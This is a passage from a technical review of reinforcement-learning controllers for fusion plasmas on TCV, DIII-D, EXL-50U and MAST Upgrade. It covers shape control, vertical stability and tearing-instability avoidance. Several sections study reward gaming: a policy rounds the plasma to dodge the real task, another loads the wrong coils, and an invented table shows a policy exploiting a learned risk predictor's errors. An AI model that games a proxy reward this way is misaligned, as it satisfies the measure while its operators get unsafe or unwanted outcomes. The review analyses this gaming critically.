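The approach also helped with a hardware fault. When the current in a TCV coil reverses direction and the controller commands too low a voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for a long time. The group found this hard to model, so they left it out of the simulator and added a reward term that penalized coil currents near zero. The trained policy then commanded higher voltages whenever a current had to change sign, which moved the current quickly through the range near zero, both in the simulator and on TCV.

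This is an efficient repair, but it depended on engineers who already knew about the fault. The limits also exist only as habits in the network's weights. Nothing in the network checks a coil current against its maximum during a shot, and a policy that never crossed the limit in training may still do so in a plasma unlike those it trained on. (More general methods for constraints come up with the problem of shutting a plasma down.)

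### Accuracy on TCV

Degrave and colleagues considered errors within 5 kA in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape a reasonable target for these experiments. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which weight large deviations more heavily than a plain average.

| Plasma on TCV | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of basic manoeuvres | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Height 1.9 times the width | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
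| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

A plasma with negative triangularity has a D-shaped cross-section that faces the opposite way from the usual one. The snowflake has two X-points close together, which are points where the edge of the plasma crosses itself. The legs that extend from an X-point carry exhaust to the wall, so a second X-point spreads the heat over more places. The policy brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm. Their positions were off by 3.7 cm, much more than the error for the edge as a whole.

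All the current and shape errors meet the group's standard. The heated plasma is the most informative case because FGE does not model heating, so the policy could handle the rise in pressure only through its training on varied plasmas. The group also ran this policy in a second shot without heating. The two shots were very similar until the heating began, which is some evidence of repeatability, though from only one pair.

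The most unusual demonstration had two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the chamber at once. The policy held both for the full 200 ms of the test while raising the current in each.

### Solutions nobody had asked for

In one experiment, the group rewarded the policy only for holding the plasma's position and current. The policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the hardest part of the task because a round plasma has no vertical instability. This solution works very well for someone who only wants a steady plasma, but it would be useless to a physicist who needs an elongated one and didn't specify the shape.

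Another shortcut left the plasma fine but put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. Two coil circuits at the centre of TCV normally drive the plasma current. At first the reward did not account for the balance between them, and the policy tended to use some of the shaping coils to do the work of one of the circuits. In later shots, the group added a reward for keeping the two currents close together. An engineer designing the loops by hand would probably have avoided this problem, because conventional designs strictly separate the jobs of the two kinds of coil.

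### Removing a steady error

Some quantities on TCV, such as the elongation, settled slightly off target. The integral term of a PID controller corrects this kind of error by summing past errors, so the command keeps changing as long as any error remains. A policy without memory cannot keep such a sum. Degrave and colleagues considered giving the actor a memory but warned that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator's dynamics.

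Tracey and colleagues found a simpler way. They computed the average error in the plasma current since the start of control,

ē(t) = (1/t) · Σᵢ eᵢ

where t counts the control steps, and gave it to the policy as an additional input. In simulation this greatly reduced the bias in the current, while the shape errors became slightly larger. The TCV experiments in the same work tested other improvements, so the evidence for this one comes from the simulator.

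An average is also weaker than an integral. If the error stays at 1 kA, the integral keeps growing but the average settles at 1 kA, and the policy can settle too, leaving the error uncorrected. After one second, each new reading makes up only one ten-thousandth of the average. The group chose the average because it keeps the network's inputs in a convenient numerical range, and mentions an average that favours recent errors as an alternative.

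### Stricter rewards

Tracey's group also looked at how the reward scores an error. For an error e, the score is

q(e) = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − g)/(b − g)))

with a maximum of 1. The designer chooses g, the error that counts as good, and b, the error that counts as bad and scores 0.1. The original settings for the shape were g = 0.5 cm and b = 5 cm. Any error below 0.5 cm then earned full marks, so training had no reason to reduce it further. With g = 0 and b = 2.5 cm, an error of 0.5 cm scores only 0.71. For the task of holding a simple shape, the stricter setting cut the average simulated error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

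Strictness can also prevent learning. An error of 5 cm scores 0.1 under the old settings but about 0.006 under the new ones, so a policy that starts far from the target can hardly tell whether it is improving. The way the scores are combined makes this worse. The formula is

r = Σ wᵢqᵢe^(αqᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αqᵢ)

where the wᵢ are weights and α is negative. With equal weights and α = −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, whereas their plain average is 0.6. One hopeless component can therefore hide progress in all the others. When the group trained a snowflake policy with strict X-point scoring from the beginning, it typically failed to bring the second X-point into the right place. Training first with the lenient reward and then with the strict one reduced the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. The same amount of extra training with the lenient reward only reached 0.54 cm.

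All these figures come from simulation. Tracey and colleagues then ran policies on TCV:

| Task and quantity | Policy | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape, edge error | Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Simple shape, edge error | Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Simple shape, edge error | Updated software and strict reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Snowflake, X-point error | Policy from the 2022 work | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
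| Snowflake, X-point error | Strict reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

For the simple shape, the strict reward halved the error in the simulator but increased it on the machine. The group suspects the cause was the plasma's resistance, which was near the edge of the range used in training. That would fit with the error starting low and growing during the shot. With one shot per policy, the 0.16 cm difference could also be chance. Either way, the simulator was no longer a useful guide to further improvement on this task, and the group concluded that effort should now go into narrowing the gap between the simulator and the machine.

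In the snowflake experiment on TCV, the strict reward halved the X-point error, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after handover. Its vertical oscillations had been growing, and its edge had been switching between the two X-points. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time when the policy had control, so the table shows an improvement for a shot that ended in the kind of failure a controller is meant to prevent. Tracking error is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a short record of successful shots with small errors is weak evidence of how often control fails.

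### Shorter training

In training, FGE typically needs about two seconds of computing for each 0.1 ms step, so simulating one second takes more than five hours. In the sequence of basic manoeuvres, the policy also has to get through all the earlier stages and then discover how to form an X-point at the right moment. Its score could stay near 80 out of 100 for days before it learned to do this.

Tracey and colleagues split the sequence into three parts and started some of the simulators at the beginning of each part. This cut the training time needed to reach a score of 96 from 40 hours to about 10. The starting states did not quite match the states at the end of the previous part, so the policy might have learned to make abrupt changes where the parts met. A shot on TCV showed no such changes.

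Old policies can sometimes be reused. In simulation, a policy that scored 98.5 on its own task scored 97.3 when the target shape moved down by 2 cm, 84.7 at 10 cm and 33.5 at 20 cm. Starting new training from the old weights helped for small shifts but seemed to do harm for the 20 cm shift. A physicist who wants a substantially different plasma therefore has to train a new policy.

### DIII-D without real-time reconstruction

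Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of controller to DIII-D. The standard system there reconstructs the plasma's edge during the shot and compares the magnetic flux at chosen points on the target edge, a method called isoflux control. If the flux is equal at all the points, they lie on the same magnetic surface. PID rules turn the differences into commands for 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, while a separate loop corrects the vertical position 20,000 times a second. The learned policy replaced the reconstruction and the shape loop, and computed commands for the power electronics directly from raw magnetic readings. Operators could leave the fast vertical loop on or switch it off.

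Its critic had no memory, but it didn't have to infer the hidden state because the simulator supplied information that no sensor can: the true edge of the simulated plasma, its centre and X-points, the readings without noise, and the rates at which all these were changing. In a comparison, training with this critic took about half as long as with an ordinary one and ended with a higher reward.

The group's simulator, NSFsim, also models how heat spreads through the plasma, and the treatment of heat mattered. To train their first controllers, they started each run at a random temperature but left out beam heating, so every simulated plasma cooled during the run. On DIII-D, one of these controllers held the centre of the plasma for three seconds, although no training run had lasted longer than one second. When the operators switched off the fast vertical loop, the quality of control didn't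 change. But the heating power was higher than in the shot the controller had trained on, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall. A second controller, trained on a plasma with little heating, made larger errors under 7.5 MW of beam power, and they disappeared when the beams went off.

For later controllers, the group used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4 and kept them constant during each run. With these controllers, changes in heating and fuel pellet injections had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre or X-point. The shape stayed within about 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm.

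The remaining error was mainly in the X-point's height. Over the last 100 ms of control in 11 shots, the X-point was typically off by 4 cm vertically and 0.4 cm horizontally. The errors clustered around one value, which suggests a consistent fault in the model. Subbotin and colleagues explain that the X-point's height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which training did not control. The policy receives no measurement of the X-point, so it can't correct the error even with more time in control.

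They also argue that the random ranges used in training define the conditions in which the controller should work. Because a power plant would run in a narrow set of conditions, its operators could treat anything outside the trained range as a fault and start the protection system. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing whether the plasma is inside the range. The ranges here concern temperatures and profiles, which the same group describes as rarely available in real time.

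### Changing shapes and missing sensors

Each of those policies held one shape and needed its full set of sensors. A year later, most of the same team addressed both limitations in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026). They trained a single policy on 120 shapes chosen from past DIII-D shots and gave it a new target every 0.25 seconds. At the start of each simulated run, they disabled each magnetic sensor with 30 per cent probability. The policy received an average value in place of each missing reading, with no indication that the sensor was disabled.

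On DIII-D, 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors were out of service. With the same sensors disabled in the simulator, the policy's mean shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained for exactly that set of failures. Disabling only 10 per cent of the sensors in training raised the error to 5.4 cm, while disabling 50 per cent lowered it to 3.9 cm but made the policy lose the X-point for some shapes. Both training and the experiments kept the set of missing sensors fixed throughout each run, so the policy has not been tested on a sensor failing in the middle of a shot.

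The group then compared the policy with DIII-D's isoflux controller in a second, independent simulator and ran the policy alone on the machine. Each cell gives the mean shape error, then the X-point error.

| Task | Isoflux, simulated | Learned, simulated | Learned, on DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fixed shape | 1.87 / 1.04 cm | 4.50 / 2.76 cm | 3.41 / 6.91 cm |
| Moving X-point, first position | 2.73 / 1.42 cm | 3.42 / 2.50 cm | 2.58 / 2.80 cm |
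| Moving X-point, second position | 2.65 / 2.76 cm | 3.73 / 2.63 cm | 3.16 / 4.15 cm |

The conventional controller had the lower shape error in all three simulated tasks. Sorokin and colleagues point out that engineers had tuned it for this particular operating point. Neither simulator reproduced the 6.91 cm X-point error seen on the machine. One possible cause is a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. The reconstruction code has been calibrated to correct for such an offset, so isoflux control is unaffected, but the learned policy receives the raw readings. If so, removing the reconstruction also removed years of accumulated corrections that nobody had put into the simulator.

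### Vertical control on EXL-50U

EXL-50U, run by the Chinese company ENN, is a spherical tokamak, a compact type with a narrow central column. In a series of 251 shots, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, and 77 per cent of those disruptions came from a loss of vertical position. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures as the motivation for a learned controller used only to hold the plasma at the right height.

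Their policy takes in the vertical displacement and sets the voltage of one coil circuit, between −180 and 180 V. The reward for each step is the reduction in the distance from the midplane,

rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one. The formula contains no charge for the voltage used.

For training, the group reconstructed a past shot as a linear model whose coefficients change every 10 ms. To make such models agree well with the real machine, they had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one shot and 2.3 for another, and add realistic noise. Without those corrections, the model of the second shot tended to swing widely or lose control completely, whereas the real plasma had only oscillated. The group trained the policy on this second shot.

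The simulated comparison used a different shot from the one used for training. Each controller had to move the plasma up by 5 cm, hold it there and bring it back, all within 250 ms. One was an LQR controller, which is the feedback half of the LQG method and relies on the model being right. An integral of the error was also added to both the LQR controller and the learned one. The error in the table is multiplied by the time at which it occurs, so late errors count more.

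| Controller (simulation only) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned with integral | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The learned policy alone had twice the error of PID, though it used about a third less voltage. Adding an integral term to the policy gave the best result, and adding one to the LQR controller improved it tenfold. Much of the benefit therefore comes from integral control, one of the oldest ideas in control engineering. The comparison may also favour the learned controllers, because the integral term in the simulated PID controller was set 12.5 times weaker than in the version the group had used to reproduce the machine's behaviour.

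On EXL-50U itself, the policy took over in more than ten shots and kept the plasma stable while it had control. The group evaluated seven of these shots by comparing the last 100 ms under PID with the first 100 ms under the policy. Average errors were mostly between 1 and 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. This is decent evidence that the policy can match PID in a steady plasma with less voltage, although 100 ms is short and PID always went first.

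In one shot the policy stayed in control for another 100 ms while the plasma current was falling. The plasma drifted from the midplane and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to changes in the plasma, which no longer matched the training model. They expect better control in this phase to require a policy that is designed for more variation or adapts during the shot.

A second group on the same machine, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), gave its policy a broader but slower task. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, they trained it to regulate the plasma current and position through the central solenoid and five pairs of coils. Their simulator treats the plasma as a rigid conductor that moves without changing shape. This makes training fast and can be accurate enough when the policy does not control the shape.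 The policy ran for up to 650 ms on the machine, but it was too slow for the vertical instability, so a PID controller still ran the coils that deal with it. When the group compared the model with a real shot, the simulated vertical position was also the least accurate of the three quantities.

### The case for conventional controllers

Conventional controllers can probably do everything in these experiments. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have stabilised even the droplets, but say this would have taken a great deal of work: computing the coil currents in advance, writing new real-time estimators, tuning the loops and managing the handover. With the learned approach, they changed the starting state in the simulator and wrote a new reward.

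The reply is fair for a research machine like TCV, where physicists keep asking for new shapes. But some of the work has moved to designing the reward and improving the simulator. In a November 2023 talk, Brendan Tracey, speaking for Degrave and colleagues, said that deployment "mostly just worked", but that stable control had required repeated changes to both. Nobody in these projects has published the engineering hours for both approaches. The advantage also shrinks for a power plant, which would run a few plasmas for years, so engineers could tune a controller for each.

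The same talk described what an operator gives up by replacing PID control with a learned policy. In a PID system, a setting usually relates clearly to some aspect of the machine's behaviour, and integral control nominally brings the steady error to zero. The learned policy is a black box and is not guaranteed to remove that error if an external disturbance affects the plasma. When the plasma on DIII-D settled 4 cm from its target, the network had no setting for the height of the X-point that the engineers could adjust. They had to form a theory about the simulator, and would have to retrain the network to correct the error.

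There is a way to use learning without giving all this up. A common conventional method describes how small changes in the coil currents, δI, alter the shape, δs, by a matrix J:

δs = J · δI

Inverting this relation gives a virtual circuit for each shape parameter, which is a combination of currents that changes that parameter and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Engineers normally compute virtual circuits in advance for a few reference plasmas and switch between them on a schedule, which works less well when the plasma departs from the plan. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, used neural networks on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade to compute a new J about every 5 ms. They left the feedback rule, its settings and the machine protection unchanged. An engineer can read the matrix, compare it with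 one from a physics code, and return to the scheduled virtual circuit for any single shape parameter.

The group used the same networks in four kinds of shot without retraining. In the simplest, the plasma held its shape to the planned end. In the most ambitious test, the controller handled all seven available shape parameters at once, and the shot also reached its planned end, though with temporary departures from the target. The group did not have enough machine time to compare the networks systematically with the usual schedules, so it does not claim better control.

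Even in this cautious arrangement, the plasma can behave differently from the simulation. In one shot the controller stretched the plasma and moved its exhaust leg as planned, but lost control of the shape at about 380 ms, when the plasma interacted with the "nose" at the entrance to the exhaust region. The simulation run before the shot had not shown this. Amorisco and colleagues note that the controller regulated six shape parameters but not the position of the leg at the nose. A modest error in the model could therefore have left the plasma out of place there while the six parameters stayed close to their targets.

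## Avoiding tearing instabilities that must be predicted

The magnetic controllers on TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U correct errors in the plasma's position and shape after sensors detect them. Waiting for detection is often too late for a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects in a different pattern. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, call it the leading cause of disruptions. They trained a policy to avoid it on DIII-D. The policy's reward came from a second neural network that predicts the risk of instability, so errors in those predictions could lead to errors in control.

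### How a magnetic island grows

The safety factor q is the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each time it goes round the short way. Where q = 2, a line rejoins itself after two long turns and one short one, so a small magnetic disturbance with the same pattern pushes it the same way on every circuit. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, the lines can break and reconnect, forming a separate bundle called a magnetic island.

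Heat crosses an island quickly, so the pressure inside it evens out. Part of the plasma's current, the bootstrap current, depends on the pressure changing with radius (Kolemen, 2015). Without that change, the island loses its bootstrap current, and the loss makes it grow. Very small islands shrink again because other effects outweigh the missing current. A high-pressure plasma can therefore run steadily for seconds, until some other disturbance creates an island wide enough to keep growing.

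Bardóczi, Richner and colleagues (2024), in *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation*, studied 144 shots that imitated the plasma planned for ITER. In more than 70 per cent of the plasmas, smaller magnetic disturbances were rotating in step when the instability began. This tends to happen when the core stops rotating faster than the layer around q = 2. The timing was close to random. In each half-second after the plasma reached full pressure, about the same fraction of the surviving shots became unstable, and the average survival time was about 2 seconds. An earlier analysis of more than 13,000 shots, *The onset distribution of rotating m, n = 2, 1 tearing modes* (2023), found a nearly constant onset rate in most conditions, but a rising one when q near the plasma's edge was low, as it will be in ITER.

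### Why it is risky to wait

In one DIII-D shot of this type, the instability appeared at 3.25 seconds. By 3.4 seconds the island had stopped rotating and locked to the wall, and at 3.8 seconds the plasma disrupted. Seo and Kim's group explains that low q at the edge puts the q = 2 surface close to the wall, and that a slowly rotating island locks easily. The plasma also loses energy, which it does not recover even if a controller later removes the island.

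Operators can fill the gap in the current by aiming microwaves at the island. *Development of robust and multi-mode control of tearing in DIII-D* describes a "catch-and-subdue" function that switches the microwaves on when an instability appears. But Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* that the mirrors that aim the microwaves turn only about 5° in 100 ms. That moves the heated spot about 7.5 per cent of the distance from the plasma's centre to its edge. In the 150 ms before the island locked, the spot could have moved only about 11 per cent of that distance.

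Operators can also keep the microwaves on target from the start. Bardóczi, La Haye and colleagues (2023) reported the first success with this approach in ITER-like plasmas with little rotation on DIII-D, in *Direct preemptive stabilization of neoclassical tearing modes by electron cyclotron current drive*. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues point out in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that this ties up more power than the task needs. With a good forecast, operators could use that power for other jobs until the risk rises.

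### A network that estimates the risk

Computing tearing stability from physics takes too long to do during a shot, so Seo, Conlin and colleagues, in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak* (2023), trained a neural network on data from past experiments to estimate it. The network takes five measured profiles (electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, q and pressure) and 11 planned settings, including the beam power and the plasma's shape. It predicts the normalised pressure βₙ and a score for the likelihood of tearing, both 25 ms ahead. βₙ is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure, adjusted for the plasma's size, current and magnetic field. The tearing score, called tearability, ranges from 0 to 1.

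The data came from 8,505 shots between 2011 and 2022, cut into 639,555 time slices. Magnetic sensors showed which slices were unstable. Unstable slices were rare, so the group repeated them in training until they matched the stable ones in number. This raised the network's AUC from 0.887 to 0.907, averaged over ten networks of the same design. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random unstable slice above a random stable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The group describes dividing samples, rather than whole shots, between training and testing. If slices from one shot ended up in both sets, 0.907 somewhat overstates how well the network would perform on new shots.

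Because of the repetition, half the slices in the training data were unstable, so a tearability of 0.5 on the real machine corresponds to much less than a 50 per cent chance of tearing.

In the shot that locked at 3.4 seconds, the score rose 250 ms before the instability began. In another shot with almost identical settings, the score stayed near zero and the plasma stayed stable. In a third, the score was close to 1 for more than a second before anything happened. Seo and colleagues explain that a high score means the plasma is vulnerable, but tearing still needs a disturbance to set it off. This explanation is physically reasonable, but it makes the predictor hard to check, because a high score followed by a second of calm could be a correct warning or a false alarm.

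### A policy trained against the predictor

The simplest response to a high score is to reduce the heating. Seo and Kim's group tried this in one shot, cutting the beam power from 7 to 3 MW. The score fell to zero and the plasma lasted more than a second longer, but then the score rose again and the plasma tore. Lowering the pressure can make tearing more likely in some conditions, so a rule that always cuts the power will sometimes do harm. The group therefore trained a policy to set both the total beam power and the triangularity of the upper part of the plasma, a measure of how D-shaped it is.

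The policy sees the same five profiles as the predictor. Its reward is

R = βₙ, if T < k
R = k − T, otherwise

where βₙ and T are the predicted pressure and tearability 25 ms later, and k is a threshold that the designers choose. With k = 0.5, a plasma with βₙ = 2.2 scores 2.2 when T is 0.49 but −0.01 when T is 0.51. This steep drop teaches the policy to put the threshold before pressure. Below the threshold, however, lower risk earns nothing. A tearability of 0.49 is as good as 0.01, and the policy gains by raising the pressure until it is just under the limit.

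Each training case began with profiles from a real shot. The policy proposed a beam power and a triangularity, the predictor returned βₙ and T, and the algorithm computed the reward. Because the predictor doesn't output new profiles, the policy did not practice planning a sequence of actions. During the experiments, DIII-D's ordinary control software turned the policy's two commands into coil currents and settings for eight beams. It also held q near the edge at about 3 and limited the beams' torque to 1 N·m, to keep the plasma similar to ITER's.

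### The shots on DIII-D

The group describes two comparison shots and four under the policy:

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target βₙ = 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target βₙ = 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
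| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| 193282 | Policy, with 1.8 MW of added microwaves | Fault in plasma current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

Shot 193280 is the best result. It avoided the tearing that ended shot 193273, and its total pressure over the shot was higher than in the stable comparison shot. When the group later ran the predictor on data from 193273, it predicted the tearing about 200 ms in advance. In 193281, the policy raised the pressure more aggressively early on, and the tearability then stayed around 0.7.

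The most cautious policy failed. With k = 0.2, it kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds. The predictor then forecast the instability 300 ms before the disruption, and the policy commanded a reduction in beam power, but the power was already at its lower limit. Operators had set this limit to stop the plasma from dropping into a state with poorer confinement. The group had not included the limit in training, so the policy had never learned to keep the power far enough above it to allow an emergency cut. In discharge 193282, the disruption followed a loss of plasma current that, according to the group, was unrelated to the policy.

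These results are encouraging but don't establish how reliable the policy is. If plasmas without useful control survived for 2 seconds on average, as in the 144 shots that Bardóczi's group studied, and tearing were equally likely at every moment, about 22 per cent would last 3 seconds. Leaving out the shot with the current fault, the chance that at least two of three shots would last that long is about 13 per cent. This estimate is rough because the tearing rate depends on pressure and other conditions. One shot at each threshold also can't show that 0.5 is better than 0.2.

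Seo and colleagues reply that the policy acts many times in each shot, so each shot provides more evidence than one with fixed settings would. This is true for questions such as whether the policy reacts to a rising score, but much less so for how often plasmas disrupt, since each shot has only one ending and its successive moments are closely related. The group also points out that every earlier shot in the session disrupted except 193266. But in some of those shots the plasma tore before the policy was due to take over, and the group counted them as shots without the policy. Since a plasma had to survive until the handover to count as a shot with the policy, the comparison favors the policy more than it should.

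The US Department of Energy wrote in its summary *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) that the controller "successfully maintained plasma stability", but did not give the number of shots. The description is fair for two of the four shots.

### How a policy can exploit its predictor

The reward depends on the predicted risk, so training favours any action that lowers the prediction, whether or not it makes the plasma safer. Here is an invented example with k = 0.5, in which a policy can choose between four settings:

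| Setting (invented) | Pressure βₙ | Predicted risk | True risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.1 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

The predictor is exactly right about three of the four settings but wrong about D, the most dangerous one, and the policy learns to choose D. Random choices would encounter the error a quarter of the time, but the trained policy encounters it every time. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictor is right about the settings a policy chooses after training against it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) calls this model exploitation and treats it as a general problem for policies trained on learned models.

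Nobody has shown that this happened on DIII-D, and some evidence suggests it did not. Every training case started from real profiles and looked only 25 ms ahead, so the policy could not drift away from real plasmas over a long series of predicted states. The group also limited the two commands to ranges used in similar experiments. It compared the predictor's inputs during the controlled shots with the training data and found that they were neither unusually close to the center of the data nor far outside it. The plasma stayed stable in two shots, and the predictor gave a correct warning in the shot that failed at k = 0.2.

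One reason for doubt is that the policy changed the upper triangularity by much more than is typical, as Seo and Kim's group notes, so the predictor probably had few examples of such changes. Even when each input is within its usual range, the combination can be unusual. Another is that the predictor takes the planned beam power and shape as inputs, so the policy can lower the score just by choosing different settings, before the plasma has changed.

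The group's largest test can't settle whether the policy exploits the predictor. In 1,000 samples from past experiments, the policy lowered tearability in 98.6 per cent of the cases where tearability was above 0.5. But the same predictor supplied those values, so the test shows only that the policy learned to lower the predictor's output. Independent evidence would have to come from the machine. If tearing followed a predicted tearability of 0.4 more often under the policy than in ordinary shots, that would be a clear sign of exploitation, but finding out would take many more shots.

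### Penalties for uncertainty

A common remedy is to train several networks on different samples of the data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the adjusted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u is the uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the invented example, suppose five networks give setting D risks of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their average is still 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the standard deviation for B is only 0.02, then λ = 1 gives D a reward of 2.36 and B 2.08, so the policy still chooses D. With λ = 5, D's reward falls to 1.8 and B's to 2.0, so the policy chooses B.

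A robot experiment showed the same dependence on λ. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on a model learned from recorded data. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model but failed badly when tested on the real dynamics. With λ = 1, they did well in both.

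The penalty only works if the networks disagree where they are wrong. Networks trained on the same shots can make the same mistake, and if all five predicted a risk of 0.4 for D, the penalty would vanish. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that misjudged uncertainty often makes the resulting policies worse. The MOReL method builds a deliberately pessimistic model that penalizes the policy for leaving the region covered by past data. This is safer, but it also makes the policy less likely to find an untried but better way to run the plasma.

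Seo and Conlin's group trained ten predictors in 2023 and plotted the spread of their predictions, but the reward in the 2024 experiment has no term for disagreement between predictors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), also on DIII-D, measures this disagreement using an ensemble trained on about 18,000 shots.

### Steering microwaves by a fixed rule

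A later DIII-D controller keeps the learned prediction but replaces the learned policy with a hand-written rule. Its predictor is a survival model, the kind of statistical model doctors use to estimate how long patients will live. It gives the probability that tearing will begin within a chosen time. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained it on 6,050 shots, of which 1,476 had tearing, and held out whole shots for testing. Its AUC of 0.85 isn't comparable with the earlier predictor's 0.907, because the survival model predicts much further ahead and had a stricter test.

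The group needed about 200 ms of warning to redirect the microwaves and change the plasma. With an alarm threshold of 20 per cent, the model gave more than 500 ms of warning for most of the tearing it detected. The group measured warning time from the last time the risk crossed the threshold, so early alarms that had faded did not count. It treated any warning under 100 ms as a miss, which happened in only 21 of the 1,476 shots. The warning times exclude tearing that the model missed altogether.

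The rule runs in PACMAN, software that hosts several learned controllers on DIII-D. Normally the microwaves drive current across a broad region away from the plasma's centre. When the predicted risk passes 10 per cent, the controller aims one microwave source at the q = 2 surface, and when it passes 20 per cent, it aims a second source there too. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the controller smooths the risk first, so that one bad reading doesn't move the mirrors that steer the microwaves. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues kept everything else constant and used feedback control only to aim the microwaves.

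The experiment had 11 shots, in a high-performance plasma that was not the ITER baseline. Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe ten of them:

| Shots | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 199597–199599 | Unstable reference conditions | Tearing, correctly predicted |
| 199600–199601 | Extra microwave power | Stable, correctly predicted |
| 199602–199603 | Lower plasma current | Tearing, not predicted |
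| 199605–199607 | Reference conditions with steering | High risk predicted, no tearing |

The three steered shots are good evidence that the method can work, though the sample is very small. If steering made no difference and three of the six shots tore, the three that didn't would all be the steered ones one time in 20. The steered shots also came last, so a gradual change in the machine could have helped. Farre-Kaga and colleagues count nine correct predictions out of 11, or 82 per cent. Their count includes the three steered shots, but nobody can know whether those would have torn without steering.

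In the two shots that the model got wrong, a different magnetic instability set off the tearing. The model's inputs didn't include the magnetic signals that would have shown this instability directly. The group had left them out because the training labels came from signals of the same kind and the model might have relied on them too heavily. A fixed rule doesn't protect against an instability that the model misses, because the mirrors don't move if the predicted risk stays low.

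The rule does remove the pressure to find such blind spots, because nobody trained it to lower the predicted risk. It encounters the predictor's errors only as often as the plasma happens to produce them. The predictor also has no input for the mirror angles, so turning a mirror can lower the predicted risk only through its effects on the plasma, such as changes in the measured current or density. People could still bring back some exploitation by tuning the thresholds until the predicted risk looks good, but they would be adjusting a few numbers rather than thousands of network weights.

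The consequences of an error are also easier to predict. A false alarm diverts microwave power from its usual use, and a missed alarm leaves the plasma roughly as it would have been without the controller. Operators can change a threshold between shots, whereas Seo and Kim's group trained a separate policy for each value of k. The steering relies on physics that experiments had confirmed without a learned predictor. But the rule cannot trade pressure against risk, which was the reason for training a policy.

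Farre-Kaga and colleagues have since tested ECHO, an optimiser for DIII-D's microwave system that also acts on a learned model. It searches for the mirror angles and powers that best produce a requested heating pattern, and finds new ones if a source fails during a shot. The model is a neural network trained on 2.2 million runs of a physics code that traces the microwaves through the plasma. In principle, the search could exploit errors in this network too, but the researchers used the physics code and measurements of the plasma to check after the shot where the microwaves really went. No comparably trusted code exists for tearing, so a policy's mistakes about risk may show up only when a plasma tears.

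## Controlling temperature and rotation from imperfect measurements

A controller for the temperature or rotation inside a plasma uses profiles that have to be estimated, and DIII-D has two versions of these estimates. After a shot, a program called ZIPFIT fits smooth, physically constrained curves to the measurements. During the shot, the control system uses RTCAKENN, a neural network that produces profiles within milliseconds but with much more noise. Researchers train policies on the smooth profiles, which exist for many thousands of past shots, and then run the policies on the noisy ones.

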